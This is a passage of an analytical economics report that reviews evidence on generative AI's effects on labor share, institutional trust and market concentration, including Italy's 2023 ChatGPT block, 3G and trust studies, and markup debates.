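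| GitHub accounts | Chance of output on a given day (%) | Effect of the block (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1 | +0.6 | 0.8 |
| Opened in 2017 or later | 23.4 | +1.9 | 1.1 |
| Opened before 2017 | 22.9 | −0.8 | 1.1 |

The 50% fall no longer appears, and the estimate for all developers together is compatible with anything from a 4% fall in output to a 9% rise. Developers with newer accounts, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced, seem to have produced about 8% more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of the code they submitted. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often answered programming questions wrongly at the time and that beginners were slow to notice.

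That is plausible for the models of early 2023, but the evidence on output is weak. When Kreitmeir and Raschky ran the same comparison for the week before Easter 2022, before ChatGPT existed, newer accounts showed a rise of 1.6 points. That estimate is too imprecise to mean much, but it is nearly as large as the estimate for the actual block. Newer accounts were also active for about 16% more hours during the block, so they may have worked longer without getting more done per hour. The evidence for a rise in accepted code is stronger, and it survives a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

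A third analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The three studies of this event estimated a halving, no clear change and a moderate fall. Their results probably differ in large part because they count output differently.

### Getting round the block

Many Italians did not lose access for long. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a computer appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated the rise in interest in VPNs using generalized synthetic control, with other EU countries as donors. On the first working day of the block, searches for VPNs were 52 points higher than in synthetic Italy, on a scale where 100 is the peak. The gap shrank over the next three days, as one would expect if people had found a VPN. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 10% over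 the week.

Workarounds dilute the estimate, and so do people who never used ChatGPT in the first place:

measured effect = share who used ChatGPT × share of them who stayed cut off × effect of losing it

If 20% of Italian developers had used ChatGPT for work and half of them bypassed the block, only 10% of all developers would have been affected. A 4% fall in the overall average, which the 2024 study cannot exclude, would then mean a 40% fall for the affected developers. A null result from a ban that users can bypass is therefore weak evidence about how much the tool matters to its users.

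Developers who stayed cut off also had substitutes. GitHub Copilot, which many programmers preferred for writing code, kept working throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's Bard, apparently by mistake, since Google did not offer it in the European Union until July 2023.

Office workers may have found the block harder to avoid, because many employers forbid VPNs on their networks. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues ran AI-text detectors on financial analysts' work and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who followed the same companies. The comparison is clever because news about a company reaches both groups.

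### The reaction of share prices

An earlier paper by the same team covers the stock market. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 others in the EU and Britain from the same industries and of similar size and profitability. They counted firms in information and professional services as exposed to AI, and compared returns from March 31 to April 28:

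(exposed − other firms in Italy) − (exposed − other firms elsewhere) = (−4.0) − 4.7 = −8.7%

Other definitions of exposure give falls of about 7 to 9%. Smaller and younger firms did worse, which suggests to Bertomeu and colleagues that ChatGPT had been helping them compete with established rivals. But more than half of the 8.7% comes from exposed firms in other countries doing unusually well.

The size of the fall is also hard to explain by the loss of one product for a month. If a firm is worth 15 years of profits, a month's profit is 1/180 of its value, or about 0.6%, so losing all of it would not justify a 9% fall. Investors must have been either worried about something longer-lasting, perhaps harsh AI regulation in Italy, or reacting to other news. Bertomeu and colleagues mention damaged long-run confidence as a possible reason why exposed shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT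 returned. To check whether exposed firms simply react more to bad news about Italy, they looked at a credit agency's warning on Italian government debt in August 2022 and found no similar fall.

The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly. Share prices reflect the profits owners expect, so even a reliable estimate would not show what happened to workers' share of income.

### From a month's ban to labor share and trust

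AI affects labor's share of income through decisions that take far longer than four weeks. Pay contracts often last a year or more. A firm that expects to regain access to its chatbot in May does not rehire the people it stopped needing or redesign its departments.

Even if Italy's labor share had responded instantly to the four-week block on ChatGPT, the change would barely show in the statistics. Suppose ChatGPT had already lowered the labor share by a full percentage point, which is very unlikely four months after its release, and the block reversed all of it on the first day. Four weeks are 4/13 of a quarter, so the quarterly figure would rise by 0.3 points and the annual figure by 0.08. US statisticians revised their estimate for a single quarter of 2026 by more than that.

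Trust in institutions is harder to study this way because a public authority imposed the block, and Italians may have thought better or worse of their government for doing so. Any change in trust would reflect both that reaction and the effect of having less AI.

Some countries have restricted ChatGPT for longer. Kreitmeir and Raschky name China, Iran and Russia among those where it was not accessible, but these countries are poor comparisons for Italy or Denmark, and their residents still have some access to AI. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) searched scientific preprints for signs of AI-written text and found that researchers used ChatGPT more in countries that prohibited it. Coding those countries as untreated would therefore get the treatment backwards, at least for science.

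Access to AI also changes suddenly when a company releases a product later in some places than in others, or when a service breaks down. Google's delay left the EU without Bard for several months, but Europeans had ChatGPT, so the comparison is only between having one chatbot and having two. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) uses 21 complete ChatGPT outages that fell during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, and compares share trading during each outage with trading in the same minutes on the previous five days. With 21 events, a single coincidence distorts the result much less than it would with one ban. But an outage is a good test only for things that change within minutes, and none of the four indicators changes that quickly.

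### Adoption across Europe

Researchers could also compare countries over longer periods, since people took up AI at very different rates. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analyzes a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. On average, 12% used generative AI at work. The share was under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina and about a quarter in Luxembourg, and it was generally higher in northern and western Europe than in the south and east.

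AI adoption varied widely by occupation, from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of jobs to nearly 25% in the most exposed. Even among people in equally exposed occupations, graduates and those whose jobs involve more problem-solving were more likely to use AI. Exposure also led to more use in countries where more people work at computers and where more of them receive training.

Among employees exposed to AI, those with more say in how their workplace runs were also more likely to use it. If influential employees adopt AI first, a survey that simply correlates AI use with influence at work will make AI look empowering, regardless of how it affects people afterwards.

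Henseke also compared the same broad occupations across countries to test whether adoption had changed what people do at work. The comparison showed no clear effect on workers' reports that technology had removed tasks or created new ones. The survey asked about technology in general and took place mostly in the first half of 2024, so it could easily have missed an early effect of AI.

### AI patents and labor share in European regions

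Regions provide more observations than countries. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) follows 273 regions from 2000 to 2017 and tests whether labor share fell more in regions that accumulated more AI patents per worker. These are patents for technologies such as machine learning and speech recognition. The regressions include fixed effects for each region and each year.

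They report that labor share falls by 0.5 to 1.6 percent for each doubling of a region's AI patents. This slightly overstates their own coefficients. The model is in logarithms, so a doubling multiplies labor share by 2 raised to the power of the coefficient:

2^(−0.005) = 0.997 and 2^(−0.016) = 0.989

Minniti and colleagues estimate that AI may have lowered the labor share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points from an average of 52%, which is small compared with the swings in the US series.

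The sign of the result stays the same when the regression controls for productivity, investment, research spending, industrial structure and other kinds of patents, and when it allows in several ways for shocks that spread between neighboring regions. The coefficients on some of the controls are less stable. The coefficient on all other patents is +0.047 in one version and −0.029 once the share of manufacturing jobs is added, which suggests that the regression does not clearly separate some regional characteristics.

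A bigger doubt concerns what AI patents represent. The median region had 0.7 of them per million workers, so doubling the figure adds less than one patent per million workers, which can hardly displace anyone locally. The patents more likely mark regions with a growing technology sector, which also changed in other ways, possibly including house prices. Housing was central to Gutiérrez and Piton's reassessment of the global decline in labor share. Because regional output includes rents, labor share would fall in technology hubs if homes became expensive fastest there, even if AI had no effect. None of the controls in the main regressions measures rents or house prices.

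More educated workers lost more of their share than others, mainly through lower pay relative to output. In a follow-up, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) find that AI innovation reduced the cost of highly skilled labor relative to low-skilled labor by nearly 7% on average. Rising rents would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some evidence that AI is the cause.

All of these data end five years before ChatGPT, so they cannot be used to measure generative AI's effects. But they complicate the usual practice of treating pre-2022 trends as a baseline without AI. If earlier kinds of AI were already lowering labor share a little, those trends include some of AI's effect, and departures from them would understate AI's total contribution.

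### Do heavy adopters leave their old trends?

If AI is driving the recent decline in labor share, countries that adopted it early and heavily should have departed further from their own earlier trends. In two steps:

departure = actual labor share − labor share projected from the country's own past

departure = a + b × adoption + error

If the hypothesis is right, b is negative. The constant a includes whatever happened to every country, along with any effect of AI that does not depend on local adoption.

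A rough calculation shows how little this test could detect. Suppose adoption varies across the 35 countries with a standard deviation of 6 points, and departures from trend vary by 2 points for reasons unrelated to AI. (For the United States, the choice of starting year alone moves the departure by about that much.) Then

standard error of b = 2 / (6 × √34) = 0.057

To give the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect, b has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, or 0.16. Adoption in Luxembourg and in Bosnia and Herzegovina differs by about 22 points, so AI would have to create a gap of 22 × 0.16 = 3.5 points in labor share between them. The total fall in the US labor share from 2022 to 2026 was about 2 points.

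With so few countries, it is also hard to control for confounders, and AI adoption is correlated with several of them. Heavy adopters tend to be richer and to have more office work, more computers and more training. They differ in how they set wages, as Denmark's collective agreements illustrate. The inflation of 2022 also affected them differently. Prices rose about twice as fast in the Baltic states as in the euro area as a whole, and because pay lags prices, labor share there may have fallen and recovered at different times than elsewhere.

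Synthetic control would not rescue the comparison, because it needs donors that the event did not touch. ChatGPT became available in most of the world at the same time. A synthetic Luxembourg built from countries with 12% adoption has about half of Luxembourg's exposure to the treatment. If effects are proportional to adoption, the gap would recover only

(25 − 12) / 25 = 52%

of AI's effect on Luxembourg.

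Multinational companies make labor shares harder to compare between countries because they can book profits in countries that tax them lightly, often by moving patents or software there on paper. Irish GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because of such moves. If a country's output rises by a quarter on paper and pay stays the same, a labor share of 50% drops to 40% even though nobody's work has changed. Profits from AI come mostly from software and other intangible property, which is especially easy to move.

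Finally, the countries that use AI often don't sell it. Suppose a Danish firm with value added of 100 and a wage bill of 60 replaces 5 of wages with an AI subscription that costs 3. The subscription counts as a purchased input, so the firm's value added falls to 97 and its labor share falls from 60% to 56.7% (55/97). The 3 becomes revenue for an American company. If that company pays little of it to workers, US labor share also falls, even if no American uses the product. A comparison based on AI adoption would then pick up the fall in Denmark but miss the one in the United States. Patent counts can miss the fall in Denmark because they record where firms develop AI, not where it replaces people.

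### A rollout that would give a better test

A useful change in access would last for years, cover more than one product, and reach many places in an order unrelated to their economies. Mobile internet spread gradually from place to place, and economists have used that in their research. General-purpose chatbots did not spread this way, but governments could still create a similar pattern with subsidies.

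For example, the EU could offer small firms AI tools and training, region by region over three or four years, and draw lots for the order. Tax records would show pay and value added at each firm, and surveys could ask residents about trust in institutions as the program spread. Suppose half of the 273 regions in the patent study went first, and labor share again varied by 2 points for other reasons:

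standard error = 2 × √(1/137 + 1/136) = 0.24

The program could then detect an effect on labor share of about 0.7 points. If the offer raised adoption by 20 points, that would be 0.034 points for each point of adoption, making the program nearly five times as sensitive as the comparison of 35 countries. The lottery would also keep income, industry mix and institutions from biasing the estimate, because on average they would be the same in both groups.

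Subsidized firms might take customers from firms in regions still waiting for the subsidy, so the organizers would need to track trade between regions. They would also need to start fairly soon, while enough firms still don't use AI. According to Eurostat figures that Henseke cites, 13.5% of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2024, and 20% did a year later.

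## Trust in institutions: surveys and technology roll-outs

Trust is the only one of the four indicators for which economists have already isolated the effect of a new technology across much of the world. They studied mobile internet, which reached some regions years before others. Generative AI did not spread that way, and trust reacts so strongly to elections, wars and scandals that any effect of AI would be hard to detect in any country's trust data.

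### The American series

Since 1958, pollsters have asked Americans how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) collects the results. The table gives the share who answered "just about always" or "most of the time" in selected polls.

| Poll | Trust (%) |
|---|---|
| 1958 | 73 |
| 1964 | 77 |
| October 1980 | 25 |
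| October 1984 | 44 |
| June 1994 | 17 |
| October 2001 | 60 |
| May 2022 | 20 |
| September 2025 | 17 |

Trust fell 60 percentage points between 1964 and 2025, and 52 of those points were lost by October 1980. It fell 3 points between the last poll before ChatGPT's release and September 2025. That drop is well within the noise, since two polls dated two days apart in October 2008 measured trust at 17% and 31%.

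Trust is also already low. At 17%, it cannot fall by 20 points, so even a powerful new cause of distrust would look minor in the surveys compared with Vietnam and Watergate.

Gallup (2026) asks each June about confidence in institutions, from the church to Congress. Average confidence in the 14 institutions it has tracked since 1993 was 27% in June 2026, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026). It was 41% in 1998, 36% in June 2020 and already about 27% in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. The steep part of the recent decline therefore came just before generative AI, as it did in several of the labor statistics.

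Large technology companies, which are not among the 14, are an exception. Confidence in them held at 26 or 27% from 2022 to 2024, then dropped to 20% by 2026. The drop is slightly larger than chance would usually produce between two polls of this size, and a reaction against AI would probably hit these companies first. But Republicans are now about twice as likely as Democrats to have confidence in them (29% against 13%), so party politics may partly explain the drop.

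### Which institutions lost trust elsewhere

Researchers long disagreed about whether trust was falling outside the United States, partly because they looked at different institutions. Pooled surveys from 89 democracies, covering 1990 to 2019, show opposite trends for elected bodies and for the agencies that carry out their decisions:

| Institution | Trend (points a year) | Change over 29 years (points) |
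|---|---|---|
| Parliament | −0.29 | −8.4 |
| Government | −0.25 | −7.3 |
| Civil service | +0.18 | +5.2 |
| Police | +0.43 | +12.5 |

Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, including France, Italy, Brazil and South Korea, and rose in only six, among them Denmark, Sweden and New Zealand. In most countries it fluctuated without a trend. The size of the changes depends on the method, and under one alternative method trust in parliaments fell by about 18 points. Trust in the legal system had no clear trend.

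Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) covers more than 140 countries, including many that are not democracies. Median confidence in courts, elections, banks and the military is higher than it was 20 years ago, and confidence in national governments is about the same, so there has been no worldwide collapse of trust to attribute to AI or any other cause.

Governments use AI mainly in tax offices, benefit agencies and police forces, where trust was rising. Faked videos and machine-written propaganda mostly concern politicians, in whom trust was already falling. A study of AI that averages trust over all institutions could therefore miss an effect on either group.

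### Explanations that predate generative AI

Bell's timeline of trust in the United States begins with the Vietnam War, Watergate and the economic troubles of the 1970s. Trust recovered with the economy in the late 1990s, then fell after the invasion of Iraq and the financial crisis. In the democracies as a group, trust in parliaments and governments also dropped sharply after 2008. UN DESA (2024), the United Nations' department for economic and social affairs, examines inequality, economic insecurity and perceived corruption as causes of the global trends.

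In the United States, trust in government now depends in large part on party. Bell reports that between May 2024 and September 2025, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, trust in the federal government fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. The national figure moved only 5 points. The Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* finds that trust in the federal government was low but stable from May 2025 to March 2026, with people divided by party, region and economic security.

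The effect of media changes on trust is harder to measure, because it works partly through the other causes. For example, a bribe lowers trust only if people hear about it. To isolate the effect of a new medium, researchers need to compare places that got it at different times but faced the same recessions and scandals.

### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first that let people browse the web and watch videos freely on a phone. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. For each region and year they calculated the share of people living within reach of a 3G signal. In simplified form, their regression is

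confidence = γ × 3G coverage + region + year + controls + error

Region and year are fixed effects, and the controls include income, unemployment, education and age. For confidence in the national government, γ is −0.063, so moving from no coverage to full coverage lowers confidence by 6.3 percentage points. Coverage rose by 39 points in the average region over the decade:

−0.063 × 0.39 = −0.025, or −2.5 percentage points

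Average confidence was 51%, and the fall in rural areas was 3.5 points. On a combined measure, the decade's expansion lowered approval about as much as a 2.2-point rise in the national unemployment rate.

To test whether phone companies had expanded first in regions where people were already losing confidence, Guriev and colleagues looked at 452 regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points in a single year. Approval fell right after the jump and showed no significant decline before it. But by their own calculation, the test would reliably have detected an earlier decline only if approval had been falling by more than about 1.9 points a year, roughly half the estimated effect.

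Other checks partly make up for that weakness. The previous generation of networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any web pages, did not lower approval of government. 3G did not affect confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet. Guriev and colleagues also used differences in lightning, which damages phone equipment and slowed the expansion of 3G, especially in poorer countries. Regions with less lightning got 3G sooner, and confidence in government fell more there.

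In the poorer countries, the lightning method gives an effect 2.5 times as large as the ordinary comparison. An effect that large implies that more people were persuaded than 3G could have reached directly, which is possible only if people with phones passed on what they had read. That may well have happened, but the lightning results are better evidence that the effect is negative than of its size.

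The effect of 3G depended heavily on what people could find online. Where governments censored the internet, 3G had no effect on approval of the government, although it brought just as many people online. The effect was largest where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television. In the eight least corrupt countries, including Denmark, Germany and Japan, 3G *raised* approval.

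Guriev and colleagues then tested whether people were learning about real corruption, using an index of corruption incidents drawn from analysts' reports on each country. In regions with full 3G coverage, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index cut the share of people who thought their government was clean by 2.9 percentage points. In regions without 3G, the drop was 0.4 points and not statistically significant.

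Accurate information is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In European elections, the expansion of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points, and populist parties gained while other opposition parties did not. Guriev and colleagues acknowledge that better information alone cannot fully explain this, and describe how false stories spread through WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election. AI may have caused some of the effect, since recommendation algorithms already determined much of what people saw on social media.

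A flat trend can hide an effect of this size. Global confidence in national governments is about the same as it was 20 years ago, even though the roll-out of 3G appears to have lowered it by a couple of points over one of those decades.

### Why the timing of a roll-out can mislead

When places get a technology at different times, the usual regression uses places that already have it as a comparison for places that are just getting it. This isn't a problem if the effect arrives at once and then stays constant, but if the effect grows, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. Economists widely recognized this flaw only around 2018 to 2020.

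Suppose a technology lowers trust by 2 points in its first year and by 6 points from the second year on, and nothing else changes. It reaches one region in year 2 and another in year 3.

| Trust (%) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| Late region | 50 | 50 | 48 |

From year 1 to year 2 the late region is a proper comparison, and the estimate is right:

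(−2) − 0 = −2

From year 2 to year 3 the late region gets the technology, and the early region serves as its comparison:

(−2) − (−4) = +2

The early region is still losing trust because of the technology, so subtracting its change makes the technology look beneficial. With these numbers, a regression with region and year terms weights both comparisons equally and yields an estimated effect of exactly zero.

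Newer estimators avoid this by comparing each place only with places that do not have the technology yet. Guriev and colleagues repeated their event study with one of these estimators, developed by Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille, and the drop in approval remained. The method cannot use data from year 3 in the table, because every region has the technology by then. If a product reached nearly everyone in the same month, researchers would have almost nothing to compare.

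### What could play the part of 3G for generative AI

ChatGPT reached most countries at once, but some narrower roll-outs of AI could still give a usable comparison.

Public agencies often introduce software one office at a time. If a benefits agency put AI in charge of first decisions in some districts a year before others, and surveyed residents throughout, the comparison would resemble the 3G study. Ideally the agency would choose the order at random. The result would cover only that service, not AI's effects on news and campaigns.

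Language is another possibility. Guriev and colleagues cite a study by Leopoldo Fergusson and Carlos Molina, who found that after Facebook added a language to its interface, protests increased in countries where people speak it. Chatbots likewise worked well in English before they worked well in many smaller languages. But they improved gradually, and people who are keen to use AI can often do so in a second language, so it is hard to date when chatbots became useful to speakers of a given language.

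In such a study, the effect would probably differ between countries, as it did with 3G. A chatbot that explains a corrupt government's accounts could lower trust in that government, while one that the government has censored could raise it. The average effect could be close to zero even if both of these effects were large.

### Short experiments on AI and trust

Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which people read something about AI and answer questions a few minutes later. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave about 1,200 people in Britain descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some descriptions said that officials do the work. Others said that AI does the routine part and brings benefits, such as greater efficiency. A third set mentioned the benefits and a risk: that the state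 would come to depend on AI, that nobody could effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised people's sense of losing control over government by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7. When the description included a risk, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4.

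The first of these results is a problem for using trust as an indicator. The same description made people trust the government more and feel less in control of it, so a researcher who asked only about trust would have read the change as an improvement. The sizes of the effects matter less, because the scenarios were hypothetical and telling people that a system is impossible to challenge is bound to make them feel less in control.

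Fear for jobs may affect trust too. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) reports that, among 37,079 people surveyed in 38 European countries, those who expect AI to replace jobs are less satisfied with democracy than those who expect it to create them. People who already think politics is failing may also expect the worst from technology. In experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States, however, those who read that AI replaces labor reported a greater loss of trust in democracy than those who read that it creates work, and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI. Because the experiments compared a gloomy message with a hopeful one, either could have produced the gap. If the effect lasts outside the experiments, trust could fall before AI has displaced many people.

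Studies of fake material mostly measure trust in news, which is only indirect evidence about trust in the state. For *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, Song, Suau and Santos Silva (2025) asked 1,601 people in Spain and Britain in June 2023 to rate false news stories. Belief in a story did not differ significantly by whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. Current models write much better, so this is weak evidence about propaganda today.

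Video may do more harm. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick in which seeing a deepfake (a realistic fake video made with AI) lowered trust in news even among people it did not fully fool. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, adds that people who suspect fakes everywhere may reject genuine recordings. If so, AI could lower trust even among people who have never seen a fake, whom most studies would place in the comparison group.

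### Why there is no population estimate yet

There seems to be no credible estimate yet of how much AI has changed trust in institutions across a whole population. *From Aspiration to Disillusion* (Inglese, 2025) comes closest in design. It links a British panel survey with 29 rounds between 2017 and 2024 to scores for each occupation's exposure to AI. It tests whether the threat to people's jobs changed their votes and their beliefs about fairness, but not whether it changed their trust in institutions.

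Some surveys that look relevant to AI's effect on trust in institutions measure attitudes to AI instead. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) distinguishes trust in state institutions from trust in AI and from confidence that governments will regulate AI well. These can differ, since a person can distrust chatbots and still trust parliament. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey of how people view government use of AI. That survey could become a useful baseline, but people's views of government AI do not show how much of it they have dealt with.

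The first obstacle is measuring how much each person is exposed to AI. A worker's occupation gives a rough exposure score, but citizens also meet AI in search results, campaign messages, customer service and letters from the tax office, often without knowing it. There is no natural score for these encounters, so scoring people by occupation captures only the exposure that comes through their jobs.

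Occupation also brings politics with it. Democrats work in more exposed occupations than Republicans, according to *The Politics of AI*, which uses a Gallup panel of US workers. Suppose the share of Democrats is 10 points higher in exposed occupations, the share of Republicans is 10 points lower, and AI has no effect on anyone's trust. Between May 2024 and September 2025 Democrats' trust fell by 26 points and Republicans' rose by 15, so a difference-in-differences would give

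0.10 × (−26 − 15) = −4.1 points

That effect is larger than the one Guriev and colleagues attribute to a decade of 3G, and it comes entirely from a change of president. A researcher can compare people within the same party, but this assumes that Democrats in exposed jobs react to elections the same way other Democrats do.

Ordinary polls are also too small and too rare. Take two polls of 1,000 people, one before AI and one after, with half of each sample in exposed occupations and trust near 20%:

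standard error = √(4 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 500) = 3.6 points

An effect would have to be about 10 percentage points to have the usual 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a 2.5-point effect with the same probability would take around 16,000 people in each poll. Gallup repeats its American questions on institutions once a year, and Pew published only six readings of trust in government between April 2021 and September 2025. An election, a war or a bank failure can easily fall between two readings.

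### When distrust is accurate

Even a reliable estimate that AI had lowered trust would not show that people had lost influence. Much of the 3G effect seems to have come from citizens finding out what their governments were doing, and European voters then used what influence they had to vote against the parties in power. If AI helps people read budgets and court records, trust could fall for the same reason.

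High trust can be just as misleading. Americans' trust in Washington rose from 31% in January 2001 to 60% that October, after the September 11 attacks, although they had gained no more say over it. In Eastern Europe and Central Asia, trust in parliament has risen only in countries that are not democracies, such as Belarus and Russia. Some people there may be afraid to answer honestly, but effective propaganda would produce the same numbers.

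Survey questions about control are closer to the disempowerment argument than questions about trust. Wuttke and colleagues asked whether anonymous forces make the decisions that affect people's lives, and the American National Election Studies has asked since the 1950s whether people feel they have a say in what the government does. The answers are still opinions, and people can be wrong about how much say they have. But people's sense of control can move in the opposite direction from their trust, so a study that recorded both would at least detect a government becoming more popular and less answerable at the same time.

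## Market concentration and the growth of finance: evidence from firms

The evidence on market concentration and financialization comes mostly from company accounts. Both had been rising for decades before ChatGPT. Companies that were already dominant paid for much of AI's development, so a link between AI and corporate size could mean that AI helped companies grow or that large companies advanced AI. This problem mostly doesn't affect the evidence on labor share and trust.

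### The shift of sales to large firms

Every five years, the US Economic Census collects the sales and payroll of all establishments in the sectors it covers. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, used it to follow 676 industries from 1982 to 2012. In retail, the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points every five years, or about 14 points over the whole period. In manufacturing, it rose by about 6 points over the same period.

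Large firms tend to spend a smaller part of their income on wages, so this shift could lower labor share. Manufacturing industries where the top four firms' share of sales rose by an extra 10 percentage points lost about 1.5 more points of labor share. At that rate, the 6-point gain accounts for 0.9 points of the fall in manufacturing's labor share, which was about 13 points by this measure. Autor and colleagues attribute much more of the fall to business moving between firms. Both results can hold because business can move to firms with low labor shares without changing the top four's combined share of sales.

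They think the most likely causes are technology and tougher competition. Online price comparison sends customers to the most efficient seller, and expensive software pays off best for a firm with many stores. Weaker antitrust enforcement seems less likely to be the main cause, because productivity grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated, and similar trends appeared in Europe, where regulators were stricter.

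### Markups and the dispute over them

A large market share does not always bring power over prices, since a rival may be ready to take the customers of any firm that charges more. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, therefore estimated markups, meaning the ratio of a firm's price to its marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). Company accounts do not report marginal cost, but for a firm that minimizes its costs,

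markup = output elasticity of variable inputs / share of revenue spent on them

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labor, materials and other variable inputs. Suppose it is 0.85. A firm that spends 70% of its revenue on these inputs has a markup of 0.85 / 0.70 = 1.21, so its price is 21% above marginal cost. If that share falls to 53%, the markup is 1.60.

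De Loecker and colleagues found that the average markup of listed US companies rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median did not change, but firms that already had high markups raised them further and took a larger share of sales. The average profit rate rose from about 1% to 8% of sales.

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment with the same title as the original paper, report that the result depends on unreported restrictions that drop 27% of the observations. In the full sample, markups rise less until late in the period, and nearly all of the increase comes from finance and insurance firms. The 2025 version of their comment reports that the increase is modest without those firms. The original team has replied, and the critics have responded. *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review by De Loecker and Eeckhout, maintains that markups and profits have risen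 since 1980 in the United States and around the world.

Another check compares markups with profits. The Kansas City Fed's *Panel on Changing Market Structure and Implications for Monetary Policy* included the economist Chad Syverson, who pointed out that the two have to fit together:

profit share of revenue = 1 − (average cost / marginal cost) / markup

A markup of 1.21 and a profit share of 1% imply that average cost is about 20% above marginal cost. A markup of 1.61 and a profit share of 8% imply that it is about 48% above. Overhead rose from 15% to 21% of total cost, but overhead of 21% would by itself put average cost only about 27% above marginal cost. Capital costs would have to explain the rest, unless the markup estimates are too high.

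AI models are expensive to train and much cheaper to run. Suppose a company spends $10 billion to train a model and $4 billion to run it for customers who pay $12 billion. Its markup, measured as the ratio of price to running cost, is three, but it still loses $2 billion. As such companies grow, the average markup will rise even if none of them can overcharge anyone.

The dispute also makes it hard to measure a departure from the old trend in markups, because economists disagree about how steep that trend was.

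### National concentration and platform power

Measured concentration also depends on how broadly researchers define a market. Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021) quotes a working paper by Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang, who found that concentration had fallen in narrow product markets since 1994 but had risen in broader sectors. They attribute the difference to efficient firms moving into each other's markets.

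For example, suppose a sector has four products with equal sales, and each is dominated by a different firm with 80% of its sales. The two most efficient firms then expand until each has 45% of the sales of every product.

| Largest firm's share of sales (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One product | 80 | 45 |
| Whole sector | 20 | 45 |

Shoppers have more choice than before, although the sector is more concentrated. The first row is more relevant to prices, but the second may be more relevant to political influence, since a firm with 45% of a whole sector can afford more lobbyists.

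Neither row measures platform power. Suppose shoppers spend $100 on other companies' goods through an online marketplace, which keeps $15 in fees. The marketplace reports $15 in revenue, but its rankings affect all $100 of purchases. Sales data also don't measure the influence of a search engine or a social network over what people read, because users pay nothing.

The national rise in concentration mostly involves companies that, unlike Amazon, have not become dominant in several industries at once. Autor and colleagues found that the largest firm in an industry was active in 13 other industries on average in 1982 and in fewer than 9 in 2012. A finding that AI raised concentration in food manufacturing, for example, would therefore reveal little about who controls what people see and buy.

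### AI investment and firm growth before chatbots

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of AI and firm size. Companies rarely report what they spend on AI, so the study counts the people who build it instead.

They started with 180 million job advertisements and scored each skill by how often it appeared alongside core AI skills such as machine learning:

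score of a skill = jobs that ask for it and also mention core AI skills / all jobs that ask for it

TensorFlow, a machine learning library, scores 0.9, while Microsoft Office scores 0.003. The researchers then searched résumés covering about 64% of the US workforce for the highest-scoring skills and calculated the share of each company's employees who worked on AI. Across the data, this share grew more than sevenfold from 2010 to 2018.

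The main comparison covers 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector. Those whose AI share grew by one standard deviation more than average increased sales by about 20% more and employment by about 18% more over the eight years. Growth picked up two to three years after the investment, and companies that invested more had not been growing faster beforehand.

A company might still hire AI specialists because it expects to grow. To deal with this, Babina and colleagues used an instrument, meaning something that affects AI hiring but should have no other connection to growth. They identified the universities with the most AI researchers before 2010, when few businesses were interested in the subject, and calculated

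instrument = share of a company's technical staff in 2010 who graduated from those universities

Companies tend to keep recruiting from the same universities. When these universities began producing many more AI graduates, companies with existing ties could hire them more easily. With the full set of controls, the instrumented estimates are about 32 log points for sales and 33 for employment, larger than the estimates from the simple comparison, but not significantly.

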